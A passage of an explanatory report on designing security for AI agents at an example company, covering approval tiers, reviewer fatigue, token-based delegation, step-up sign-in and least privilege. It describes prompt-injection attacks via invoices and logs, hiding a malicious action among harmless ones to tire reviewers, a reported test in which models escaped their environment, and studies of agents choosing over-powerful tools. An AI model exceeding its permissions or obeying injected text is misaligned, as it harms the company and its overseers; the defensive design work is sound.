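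*L* is just as uncertain where the worst outcome is rare and very expensive. If the agent wrongly adds Leo to Payroll-Admin, he may never open a file, but a 1% chance of a salary leak costing $5 million would alone add $50,000 to *L*. Nobody at Orrin can say whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%. The formula also treats one loss of $5 million as no worse than 5,000 losses of $1,000, which is wrong for a company that could not survive the first. Orrin therefore uses the formula only for frequent actions with a limited loss, such as payments, and requires approval for every change to Payroll-Admin.

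### How many reviews one person can do

The formula treats *d* as fixed, but reviewers tend to become less careful as requests pile up, a problem called approval fatigue. Requiring an extra approval can therefore make them review other requests less carefully.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the effect on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. Turan deliberately made the set hard, with 54 ambiguous actions and 23 disguised or hostile ones. By Turan's own labels, 42 of the 125 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should never run. A guard that combined fixed rules with a language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold ran, and the others went to a reviewer.

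Turan simulated the reviewer with an equation. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until it reached its capacity, after which its chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50, for example, the chance was 80% at the sixtieth review. Turan then varied the guard's threshold to find the safest share of actions to send to review.

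| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every level of reviewer capacity, safety was highest when the guard sent some, but not all, actions for review. Sending too few let dangerous actions run without review, while sending too many tired the reviewer, who then approved dangerous actions.

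Turan says plainly that this shape follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about people. The reviewer in the model also makes no mistakes while fresh, unlike real reviewers, so the true losses would be higher. Orrin should not aim to review 64% of its agents' actions. Two thirds of the actions in Turan's model were dangerous, whereas Orrin's example assumes one in a thousand, so far fewer of Orrin's requests deserve a reviewer's time.

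An attacker can exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In another simulation with a capacity of 25, Turan compared a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to review with one that sent 26%. With fifty harmless actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against the first guard but never against the second, which held until the attacker used about a hundred. A supplier could try this on Orrin by sending dozens of slightly irregular invoices before the fraudulent one. Orrin can cap how many approvals one supplier can trigger in a day and treat any breach as a warning.

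AWS recommends an automated review first, by a model or rule set, so that people see only the ambiguous cases. But reviewers may disagree about exactly those cases. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict follower of rules. Agreement between the roles was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model labelled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and only 45 in the cautious one. People might agree more than the simulated reviewers did, but Orrin should still write down what an approver has to check, or its decisions will depend on who is on duty.

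Orrin can also set the boundary of tier 3 by the number of careful reviews the treasury clerk has time for. If the clerk has two hours a day and each review takes five minutes, the clerk can do 24. Suppose 40 payments a day exceed the amount above which a review is worthwhile. Orrin can train a second clerk, or it can raise the boundary and use another check for the payments that then fall below it. If it does neither, the clerk will have three minutes for each payment, and *d* will probably fall without anyone deciding that it should.

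### Fixed tiers and tiers that move

Under the rules described so far, the same call always gets the same tier. Fixed tiers are easy to test and to explain to an auditor, and an attacker can't get a call moved to a lower tier by behaving well for a month. But they don't reflect how often the agent has already made a call, what it read beforehand, or whether the agent itself has changed.

Repetition is the simplest of these problems. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoned log entry that leads an agent to restart a service again and again. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. At Orrin, a dishonest supplier could split $50,000 into a thousand payments of $50, all in tier 2.

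Their system keeps running totals during each task. Some limits come from the user's request, such as at most $200 per transfer, and the system blocks any call that breaks them. Others come from records of similar harmless tasks and cap the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or involve an outside party, and the amount of text the model processes. The system normally sets each of these learned limits at the 95th percentile of the past runs. When a call would exceed one, the system holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the limit by half to avoid constant interruptions.

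Du and colleagues tested the system on four sets of simulated prompt-injection attacks. On the hardest set, it cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agents completed at least as many of their users' tasks as before. On the other three sets, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

The result supports adding totals to the tiers, but one attack in six still worked on the hardest set. One likely weakness is that the model asked to reconsider is the one the attacker has just misled. Du and colleagues suggest referring such calls to the user if one is present. The totals also restart with each task, so a thousand separate invoices from one supplier would start a thousand separate counts. Orrin therefore keeps daily totals for each supplier and each requester, and moves further payments to tier 3 once a total passes the threshold for a single payment.

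Context can also change a call's tier. Surapani and colleagues propose a risk score based on the action, its target, any influence from untrusted text, the chain of delegation and departures from the agent's usual behaviour. A high score can trigger an approval or extra logging for an action that the rules otherwise permit, but the score must not replace the fixed prohibitions. Otherwise, if an attacker made four of the factors look ordinary, those four might outweigh the fifth, even when it should have stopped the call.

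*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) makes an agent's authority depend on the evidence about it. A person sets a ceiling that the agent can never exceed. Below that ceiling, the agent may do only what current evidence supports, and that evidence must be valid and apply to present conditions. Shajari's example is a trading agent whose evaluation assumed certain market conditions. When a severe disruption hits, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply. The agent's authority then shrinks, perhaps to taking smaller positions, acting only with approval or just making recommendations, and it can recover when new evidence arrives.

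Orrin's accounts-payable agent could need the same treatment. Suppose Orrin tested it on English invoices from familiar suppliers and then buys a company in Germany. The agent hasn't changed, but the tests offer little support for letting it handle German invoices. Those payments could go to tier 3 until Orrin has tested the agent on a sample of German invoices. A new version of the underlying model would raise the same doubt about every invoice.

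Shajari also deals with permission that goes out of date while an action waits in a queue. Every change in the agent's authority raises a version number, and each action carries the number that was current when it was authorised. If a trade joins the queue under version 41 and the agent's trading limit is then reduced, the version becomes 42 and the gateway rejects the old trade. This version check would be useful even to a company with fixed tiers, since Orrin may also lower a limit while payments are waiting.

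The evidence for the whole scheme is thin. Shajari ran a prototype through prepared scenarios with a simulated broker, and the prototype contracted, recovered and rejected old actions as designed. The tests covered only trading and do not show that the scheme prevents harm. The scheme can respond only to changes it detects, so somebody has to notice that the German invoices are a new condition.

Loosening a tier calls for more caution than tightening one. Orrin loses time if a tier is too strict, but it can lose money or data if a tier is too loose. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes how a company might gradually give an agent more autonomy. The company records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the results stay good, it moves one type of operation from prior approval to later review, and eventually to full autonomy. It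 restores prior approval if the results get worse, and it keeps some limits permanently.

Agreement between the agent's recommendation and the person's decision is weaker evidence than it looks. AWS warns that people approve requests reflexively when they get too many, and a clerk who approves everything will agree with the agent every time. Orrin can learn more from the outcomes, but harmful requests are rare, and a patient attacker might wait until the tier loosens. Orrin's software may therefore move an action to a stricter tier automatically, but only a named person may move one to a looser tier, and a good record is not grounds for moving an action out of tier 4.

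### Whether agents should do high-risk work at all

Having a tier for high-risk actions implies that agents should take part in them, which is hard to reconcile with the six agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the same guidance, still included that advice in September.

In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued softer guidance of its own. It advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses, expand an agent's autonomy as assurance improves, and keep human approval for high-impact actions. The guidance followed a test at OpenAI in which models running without their usual safeguards exploited an unknown software flaw, got out of their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Britain's NCSC, another of the six agencies,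 published interim advice in August that called for isolated environments, human oversight and tight access control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. DIGIT reports that the advice is mainly for organisations whose agents will have significant autonomy. Formal guidance will replace it.

Cloud providers describe high-risk work as a normal use of agents, provided that a person approves it. AWS advises that the agent recommend and a person decide when an action starts a financial transaction or could change valuable production data. Cloudflare, which runs a network and computing platform for websites, lists financial approvals and changes to access control among the common uses of human approval. Google Cloud's *Choose a design pattern for your agentic AI system* treats high-stakes decisions as a reason to build human judgment into the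 design. These companies sell platforms for running such agents, so they have a commercial interest in encouraging their use.

Part of the disagreement may be over whether "low-risk" describes a task before or after controls are applied. An agent that can only draft a payment for a clerk might count as low-risk once all the controls are in place. But Orrin rates its actions before any controls, and by that measure both of its agents break the rule.

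The rest of the disagreement depends on how much risk an approval removes. On the figures above, a $50,000 payment carries an expected loss of $50. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful payments reduces this to $25, while one who catches 13.6% reduces it only to $43.20. With the weaker reviewer, the agencies' strict reading looks more sensible than the providers' assurances. But the fair comparison is with the process the agent replaces, and fraudsters deceive human clerks too.

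Orrin can also give the agent less to do. The agencies advise companies to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive work, and much of accounts payable needs no agent. The agent could read the supplier's name, amount and order number from the invoice PDF and do nothing else. An ordinary program would then compare them with the purchase order and prepare the payment. A hidden instruction in the invoice could still corrupt the three values, but it could no longer cause a mismatch to be treated as a match. Orrin would keep the agent for disputes and odd invoices that a fixed program cannot handle, which are also the best use of the treasury clerk's time.

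## Verifying the agent and the person behind a request

When the service-desk agent sends the directory a request to add Ruth to Pricing-Read, Orrin has to check both the agent's identity and that of the employee who asked for the change, using different methods for each. Ruth has a passport that can be inspected, though she may be away when the agent sends the request. The agent has no passport, but it can hold a secret key and use it thousands of times a day.

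### Why the agent needs its own identity

The quickest way to connect a new agent is to give it an existing account, but a shared account needs every permission that any program using it needs. Suppose Orrin let both agents use the service account (an account that belongs to a program, not a person) that runs its nightly backups. The agent that reads supplier mail could then also change groups. If someone stole the account's key, Orrin could not shut out the thief without stopping the backups and both agents.

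Giving the agent an employee's login is no better. If the service-desk agent signed in as Mei, who runs the service desk, the directory would record every change it made as hers, even those she never saw. When Mei left the company, Orrin would have to either close her account, which would break the agent, or leave a former employee's account open. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that people now commonly give their own credentials to agents. It warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out a transaction so that they cannot later deny it.

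An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under her account causes the same confusion, even if she never gives it a password. NIST suggests confining such agents to a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. Orrin's two agents run on its own servers, but an analyst could still install a third one herself. Surapani and colleagues use the term "shadow agent" for an agent that the company has not registered. They warn that heavy paperwork encourages people to create shadow agents, so registering an agent has to be easier than hiding it.

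### The agent's life cycle

Orrin registers each agent before giving it a key. The record lists the agent's unique name, purpose, model and version, standing instructions, tools and data sources, who may use it, and whether it may pass work to other agents. One named person owns each agent. Mei owns the service-desk agent, so she answers for what it does and decides whether it still needs each tool. If she leaves and nobody replaces her as owner, Orrin suspends the agent.

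The record goes back to Mei whenever the model, instructions or tools change. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments without any change to its code.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to refuse any agent or key that is missing from the registry, and to compare the registry regularly with the agents that are running. This comparison can reveal an analyst's private agent, or a registered agent that nobody has used for a year but that still has a working key.

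The agent signs messages with a private key, and any system that has the matching public key can check the signature without being able to forge one. The same guidance recommends giving each agent its own keys or certificates and using connections on which both ends prove their identity.

The agent should not use a permanent password to open the directory. Many programs still do something similar with an API key, a fixed string that works for whoever holds it. NIST notes that these keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief who copies one can use it until someone notices, perhaps for months. Orrin's agents instead use their private keys to obtain tokens, which are signed electronic passes that expire after five minutes. A token stolen at a random moment works for another two and a half minutes on average.

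Orrin can prevent a thief from using a stolen token even during those minutes by tying it to the agent's private key. With a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, the agent signs a new proof for every request, and a system refuses the token without it. This stops someone who has stolen only the token, but an attacker who controls the machine the agent runs on can still have the agent sign the proofs.

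In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. They are for US government agencies and their cloud providers, but the tokens work the same way at Orrin.

#### The first credential, and proof of the code

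An agent needs a credential to request a token, so it must get its first credential some other way. If that starting secret is saved in a file, a thief can copy it. Surapani and colleagues propose separating the agent's identity from its authority to act. The identity would only establish which program is running, and the system would grant authority later, after examining the user and the requested call.

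SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs cryptographic identities, covers the first part, and SPIRE is software that implements it. The machine first proves to a central SPIRE server that it belongs to Orrin, for example with a key built into its hardware. When the agent's program starts and requests an identity, a SPIRE component on the same machine uses the operating system to identify the program. The component compares what it finds, such as a digital fingerprint of the program file, with the entry that Orrin registered. If they match, the program receives a short-lived certificate, and Orrin never has to store a secret for it.

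The certificate is evidence that the expected code is running, but an agent's behavior also depends on its model and the text it reads. Orrin's agents send their text to a model on a vendor's computers, and the vendor can replace that model without altering Orrin's program. An invoice containing malicious instructions can also change what an agent does while leaving the program intact. Orrin can include the standing instructions and the tool list in the package that SPIRE checks, but it can't include mail the agents haven't received yet.

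#### Removal

Surapani and colleagues list many reasons to withdraw an agent's access, including a finished task, a leaked credential, a changed model, an unusual pattern of calls and a detected injection. They class agents as registered, active, suspended or retired. A retired agent can do nothing, but its record remains because an investigator may later need to know which tools it had at a given time.

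The service-desk agent may have accounts in the directory, the ticket system and several applications, and someone has to close them all when Mei retires it. SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is a standard format for sending such changes from one system to others. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), notes that SCIM could create, update and revoke agent identities across systems, though it doesn't authenticate or authorize anyone. Orrin's registry can therefore close the agent's accounts in every system that supports SCIM, but Orrin still needs a list of the systems that don't.

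### One delegated request

The directory can't tell Ruth's request from Leo's by the agent's identity alone, so the call must also name the person who made the request. OAuth, the usual standard for giving software limited access through tokens, has an extension for this called token exchange, which is defined in the internet standards document RFC 8693.

Ruth signed in at 9:00. At 10:00 she asks the service-desk agent for the price lists.

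1. The chat program passes on her message with a token that names her and that only the service-desk agent should accept.
2. The agent's software sends this token to Orrin's token service, together with a token for the agent itself, and asks for permission to change group membership in the directory.
3. The token service checks that both tokens are genuine and current, that the registry lists the agent as active, and that this agent may act for Ruth. It then issues a third token.
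4. The agent's software sends the third token with the call "add Ruth to Pricing-Read". The policy decision point reads the token before it lets the call through to the directory.

The third token contains these fields, among others:

| Field | Value | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | Orrin's token service | Who issued the token |
| `sub` (subject) | Ruth | The person the agent is acting for |
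| `act` (actor) | Service-desk agent | The agent making the call |
| `aud` (audience) | Directory | The only system that should accept the token |
| `scope` | Change group membership | What the token permits |
| `exp` (expiry) | 10:05 | When the token stops working |
| `cnf` (confirmation) | Fingerprint of the agent's public key | Which key the sender has to prove it holds |
| `acr` and `auth_time` | Two factors; 9:00 | How and when Ruth signed in |

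The important claims are `sub`, which names Ruth, and `act`, which names the agent. Because the token names both, the policy decision point can require that Ruth is allowed to request the change and that the agent is allowed to make it. RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the token names only the user. The directory could not then distinguish the agent from Ruth, so Orrin's token service does not issue such tokens to agents.

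As Surapani and colleagues observe, an ordinary OAuth scope does not specify a task's purpose or when the task is complete. Ruth said she needs the price lists for a month while she covers for a colleague, but nothing in the table records the reason or the time limit.

A token can also remain valid after the facts it was based on have changed. If Orrin suspends Ruth at 10:01, her token will still work until 10:05 unless the directory rechecks it with the token service. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a hypothetical support agent that kept relying on old permission decisions after an attacker had taken over one of its components. Orrin accepts a gap of up to five minutes for tier 2, but checks with the token service at every call for tier 3.

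#### When a second agent takes over

Suppose Orrin adds an agent for software licences. Ruth also needs a licence for the pricing application, so the service-desk agent passes that part of the job to the new agent.

The licence agent makes its own exchange, presenting the token it received from the service-desk agent and one that identifies itself. The new token still has Ruth in `sub`. Its `act` field names the licence agent and contains a nested `act` field that names the service-desk agent. A third agent would add another level of nesting.

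Under RFC 8693, the receiving system must decide on access using only the token's main fields and the current agent. Earlier agents in the chain are listed for information only. A limit on the service-desk agent therefore does not restrict the licence agent unless the token service carries it over. Orrin allows an exchange to narrow the scope but never to widen it.

Other designs use the credential itself to narrow authority. Surapani and colleagues describe macaroons, tokens to which an agent can add restrictions, such as a deadline or a single target system, before passing them on. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification intended to carry the user's context along a chain of calls and reduce the authority at each step.

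None of this helps if an agent skips the exchange. Surapani and colleagues describe a chain in which the first agent gives the second only a partial account of the task, and the second calls a tool with a credential that identifies that agent but not the user. Orrin's log would then record that the licence agent had assigned a licence, but not that Ruth had asked for it. Orrin's systems can catch this by refusing any call from a licence or service-desk agent if `sub` is empty or names an agent.

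### How sure Orrin is that Ruth is Ruth

The name in `sub` is only as reliable as Ruth's sign-in and the check Orrin made when it gave her the account. That check, called identity proofing, ties the account to a person, and authentication then ties each request to the account. If Orrin had hired Ruth on a forged passport, even the best sign-in would show only that the same impostor was using the account each time.

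NIST's current digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, grade the two separately.

| Level | Identity proofing (IAL) | Authentication (AAL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The organisation checks the person's basic details against a credible source and takes some steps to link them to the person. | One factor is enough, such as a password. |
| 2 | It collects more evidence and checks it more strictly. | Two different factors, such as a device and a PIN. The service must offer a phishing-resistant option. |
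| 3 | A trained member of staff deals with the person in an on-site session and collects a biometric, such as a photograph of the face. | Two factors and a phishing-resistant method, with a private key that nobody can copy off the device. |

A third scale grades how safely one system passes the result of a sign-in to another. Under the guidelines, an organisation chooses its starting levels by the harm a failure would cause, from level 1 for low harm to level 3 for high harm, and then adjusts them. NIST applies this method to a whole online service, while Orrin applies it to its tiers. The match between tiers and levels below is Orrin's own.

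| Tier | Sign-in that Orrin requires | If the person cannot sign in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic | AAL2, at any time that working day | No access until recovery |
| 2. Notify | For account changes, AAL2 with a phishing-resistant method in the last five minutes. For small payments, the clerk's ordinary AAL2 sign-in. | New proofing at IAL2 |
| 3. Approve | AAL3 for this one action, from both the requester and the approver | New proofing at IAL3 |
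| 4. Never | No level unlocks the action | Not applicable |

Orrin could require AAL3 everywhere, but Ruth's phone backs up her key to her other devices, which AAL3 doesn't allow. She would need a separate hardware key and a spare. At an assumed $50 per key, two keys for each of the 1,200 employees would cost $120,000, compared with $6,000 for just the 60 people who request or approve tier 3 actions.

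The guidelines do not assign levels to agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the responses to another NIST request, on agent security, and reports a consensus that SP 800-63 is the right foundation but incomplete for agents. SpruceID (2026), which sells identity software, proposes levels for agents that correspond to the AALs. The levels could correspond only loosely, because an agent has no second factor in the human sense. An agent's level could instead depend on where it keeps its private key and whether a tool such as SPIRE has checked its code.

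### Step-up authentication

Ruth's request is an account change in tier 2, and her 9:00 sign-in is an hour old. Orrin asks for fresh proof of identity only when an action needs it, because people who were signed out every five minutes would soon sign in without looking. RFC 9470 standardises the exchange of messages for requesting that proof.

1. The policy decision point reads 9:00 in `auth_time`. It refuses the call with a standard error, "insufficient user authentication", and adds the level it requires and a maximum age of 300 seconds.
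2. The agent's software recognises the error and sends Ruth's browser to Orrin's sign-in service with the same two requirements.
3. Ruth signs in again at 10:01.
4. The sign-in service issues a new token with the stronger method in `acr` and 10:01 in `auth_time`. The token service copies both fields when it makes the exchange.
5. The agent's software repeats the call, and the policy decision point lets it through.

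If the token service did not copy the two fields, the policy decision point could not distinguish a fresh sign-in from an old one. Agents also need a rule for when the user is away, because an agent working through a queue at night may have nobody to ask. Orrin holds the call until the user returns.

When Ruth signs in at 10:01, the five-minute window unlocks every tier 2 account change she is allowed to request until 10:06. If an old support ticket that the agent looked up contains an injected instruction, the resulting call can use the same sign-in. Orrin therefore makes each step-up valid for only one call, and its sign-in page describes the change using the call's arguments, not the agent's message.

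#### Phishing-resistant methods

A step-up gives little protection if an attacker can pass it as Ruth. Suppose an email sends her to a copy of Orrin's sign-in page at a slightly different address. She types her password and the six-digit code from her phone, and the attacker's software enters both on the real page within seconds. An app that asks her to tap "approve" fails in a similar way. NIST describes attackers who send repeated sign-in prompts until the victim approves one without thinking.

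Passkeys and hardware security keys avoid this because Ruth has no code to give away.

1. When Ruth enrols, her device creates a pair of keys for the address of Orrin's sign-in page. Orrin stores the public key.
2. At each sign-in, Orrin's page sends the device a random number.
3. The browser tells the device which address the page really has. The device looks for a key that belongs to that address.
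4. Ruth unlocks the key with her fingerprint or a PIN, and the device signs the random number together with the address.
5. Orrin checks the signature with the stored public key.

The third step fails on the copied page because the device has no key for that page's address, even if the page convinces Ruth. An attacker can't reuse an old signature either, since the random number changes each time. The method does not protect Ruth if someone has infected her laptop and uses the session after she has signed in, or if an attacker can get Orrin to enrol a new key in her name.

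### Why account recovery is the weak path

People lose phones, so every company needs a way to enrol a new passkey without the old one. An attacker can go straight to that process. If an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating an employee's passkey and a 1 in 20 chance of persuading the service desk to replace it, the account's security depends almost entirely on the service desk's checks.

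Help desks have traditionally checked identity by asking for details such as an employee number, a manager's name or a date of birth. A colleague knows many of these details, and an outsider can buy or look up others. An agent that asks the same questions makes it easier for an impostor to try many names, because it is faster and works all night.

SP 800-63-4 allows several better methods. Ruth can use a recovery code she saved when she enrolled. Orrin can send a code to an address it has already confirmed, or she can turn to trusted contacts she named in advance. If none of these works, Orrin can repeat identity proofing. The guidelines also require Orrin to notify the account holder when someone recovers an account, which gives the real Ruth a chance to object.

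At Orrin, the service-desk agent can open an account recovery case but cannot decide it. For most employees, a staff member compares the person with the passport details and photograph recorded when they were hired. A video call is weaker evidence than it used to be because fraudsters have used faked video to obtain payments. Treasury clerks and the people who control Payroll-Admin must appear in person. For 24 hours after any recovery, the account can't request or approve anything in tier 3, so a successful impostor has to stay unnoticed for a day before reaching the most valuable actions.

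This takes away some of the speed that Orrin bought the agent for. An employee who loses a phone on a Friday evening may be unable to work until Monday. Orrin can make such cases rarer by giving each person two keys at the start.

### Keeping the check out of the conversation

If Orrin had let the agent verify people itself, an impostor could have argued with the model. The agent's standing instructions might have read "confirm the employee's identity before any password reset", leaving the model to ask questions and judge the answers. The impostor could then claim that a colleague had already verified him, paste in a message that looked like a confirmation from the sign-in service, or keep rephrasing until one version worked, much as hackers reportedly did with Meta's support chatbot.

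In Orrin's design, the model has no part in the decision. Ruth's browser deals directly with the sign-in service, and the result reaches the policy decision point in a signed token. If an impostor persuades the model that he is Ruth, the model can request a password reset, but the call fails because the model can't produce the signature.

The code also has to check that the person who authenticated owns the account being reset. Suppose that Leo signs in as himself, passes the step-up and asks the agent to reset Ruth's password. His token is genuine and fresh, so a rule that checked only for recent authentication would let the call through. Orrin's rule compares `sub`, which identifies Leo, with the account in the call's arguments, which is Ruth's, and refuses the reset because they don't match.

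Credentials should stay out of the chat as well. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to request passwords and then impersonate the user, and notes that the protocol's documentation advises against asking for sensitive information this way. An injected instruction could make Orrin's agent ask for passwords in the familiar chat window and in its usual tone. Orrin tells employees never to type a code into the chat, and its software blocks messages that look like one. With passkeys, employees have nothing to type, so an attacker would gain little from such an instruction.

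### NIST's project on agent identity

A company building all this today has to combine standards that mostly predate AI agents. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, wants to show how these standards can work together. It published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April.

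The paper mostly asks questions, including which facts an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should last or change with each task, and how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. It covers agents inside a company that controls both the agent and the systems it uses. For now, it excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a supplier's agent that negotiates with Orrin's accounts-payable agent by email.

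Two of its questions concern human approval. One is how to "bind agent identity with human identity" when a person has to authorize what an agent does. The other is how to tie an agent's actions back to that authorization so that nobody can later deny it.

The tokens described above don't answer either question. A token with the clerk in `sub` and the accounts-payable agent in `act` shows that the agent was acting for the clerk at 10:05, but not that the clerk reviewed and agreed to a $50,000 payment to a particular bank account. If the agent changed the account number after the clerk's decision, the token would look the same. If the approver signs in again, that adds evidence about who was at the keyboard, but Orrin also needs a link between the decision and the exact arguments of the call.

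The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November. The August blog post, which drew on those responses, argues that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. It also finds that existing standards already cover much of what a company needs. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

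NCCoE has not yet built the example system. In mid-November its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses in place of AI). The centre had released a summary of the comments and said it would keep taking feedback, but it had not yet written a draft project description, which comes before building anything. Orrin can use the standards the project names, but it can't yet copy a tested design from NIST.

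### What a passed check leaves open

Suppose Orrin has two employees called Leo Marsh, an intern and an engineer. Mei asks the service-desk agent to remove the intern from a project group, and the agent removes the engineer. Mei had signed in with a hardware key a minute earlier, SPIRE had checked the agent's code, and the token correctly names Mei and the agent. Every identity field would have had the same value if the agent had removed the intern, so these fields can't be used to detect the mistake.

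A sign-in also doesn't show what a person intends. Ruth may want the price lists because she is covering for a colleague or because she is about to join a competitor.

Good identity records can even slow down an investigation. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. Because these actions run under a trusted agent's identity, the logs look legitimate and nobody notices for some time.

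To tell such a call from a proper one, an investigator needs to know what led to it. Booth and colleagues list a record of where an agent's prompts and data came from among the project's possible subjects. Orrin stores each call with the user's original message and a list of the documents the agent had read by then. An investigator can then see that Mei wrote "the intern", or that a change of bank details came right after an invoice from a supplier who had never asked for the change.

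## Limiting permissions to the task

The token for Ruth's request names her and the service-desk agent, but its scope is "change group membership", which covers every group at Orrin. She needed one change to one group. Orrin has to limit the permissions for each request to what it needs, without blocking ordinary work.

### Five levels of permission

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a company can apply least privilege to an agent. Orrin starts with one rule at each.

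| Level | What the company limits | Orrin's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent sees | The accounts-payable agent sees no directory tools. |
| Invocation | Whether this step needs the tool | The agent can prepare a payment only after it has read the purchase order and the delivery record. |
| Arguments | Which values a call may contain | A payment may not exceed the unpaid amount on its purchase order. |
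| Data | How much a tool returns | When the service-desk agent looks up an employee, it gets the name, department and manager, but not the home address. |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent inherits | The licence agent may assign Ruth one licence and may not change her groups. |

A short tool inventory is the easiest limit to set, but the accounts-payable agent needs "prepare payment" on its list, and the list doesn't limit the amount. The invocation rule stops the agent from paying an invoice before it has looked at the records, even if the invoice contains text urging immediate payment. The argument rule stops a payment that is larger than the order, even if the agent has read all the records and drawn the wrong conclusion.

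The data rule protects Orrin even when the agent makes no forbidden call, because the agent can't leak an address it never received. But the rule is hard to apply across several tools. Surapani and colleagues warn that permitted reads can together reveal something nobody meant to disclose. For example, an agent that can see calendars, support tickets and equipment returns might work out that a manager is about to leave.

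### Why the choice can't be left to the model

Orrin wouldn't need most of these rules if a model always chose the weakest tool that could do the job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether models do this on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could complete it, three of which had more power than it needed. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager. Three tools used the normal personnel process, with its checks and notifications, and the other three bypassed it, for instance by writing directly to the employee database.

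The ordinary tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a violation when a model used a stronger tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors caused much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. General safety training did not reliably reduce it. One training method made Qwen2.5-7B much less willing to carry out harmful requests, but its violation rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

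Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models. They labelled each tool with its power on a scale from 1 to 10, told the model to prefer the least powerful tool, or did both. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, improved the most:

| Added to the prompt | Used a stronger tool too early | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished without one |
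|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, the model often tried each of the three ordinary tools once and then used a stronger one, although any of the ordinary tools would have worked on a second attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, rarely used a stronger tool, but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks because it usually stopped and reported the errors instead of trying again.

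The tests made every ordinary tool fail on its first use, so they probably overstate how often agents use a more powerful tool than they need in normal use. Newer models may also do better. But even with both aids, Qwen3.5-397B used an unnecessary tool in two out of five tasks. Orrin can avoid the problem more simply by removing the stronger tools and having ordinary software retry calls after temporary errors.

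### One payment through the policy decision point

Removing tools enforces only the rule about the inventory. To enforce the other rules, the policy decision point must check each call, and Orrin may have to build this check itself. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of several common agent frameworks, found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but did not authorize each call by default.

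Suppose a supplier called Halden Bearings emails an invoice for $31,000. A payment this large is in tier 3, so it needs a just-in-time credential, and the treasury clerk has to review it before releasing the money.

1. Orrin's software finds the order number on the invoice and opens a task. It copies the supplier's name and the unpaid amount, $31,000, from the purchase order. It also lists the tools that the task may use and sets a deadline of 30 minutes.
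2. The agent reads the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record. The policy decision point notes each of these reads.
3. The model proposes a call to "prepare payment", with the supplier, the order number and the amount. The agent's software sends the call to the policy decision point, together with the token that names the agent and the accounts clerk it is working for.
4. The policy decision point applies the fixed prohibitions first. It then checks that the task is still open, that the agent has read both records, and that the supplier and amount agree with the purchase order. It also checks the clerk's rights and the supplier's daily total.
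5. If every check passes, the policy decision point asks the token service for a credential that permits one payment of up to $31,000 against this order. The credential works once and expires after 60 seconds. The policy decision point attaches it to the call, so the agent never holds it.
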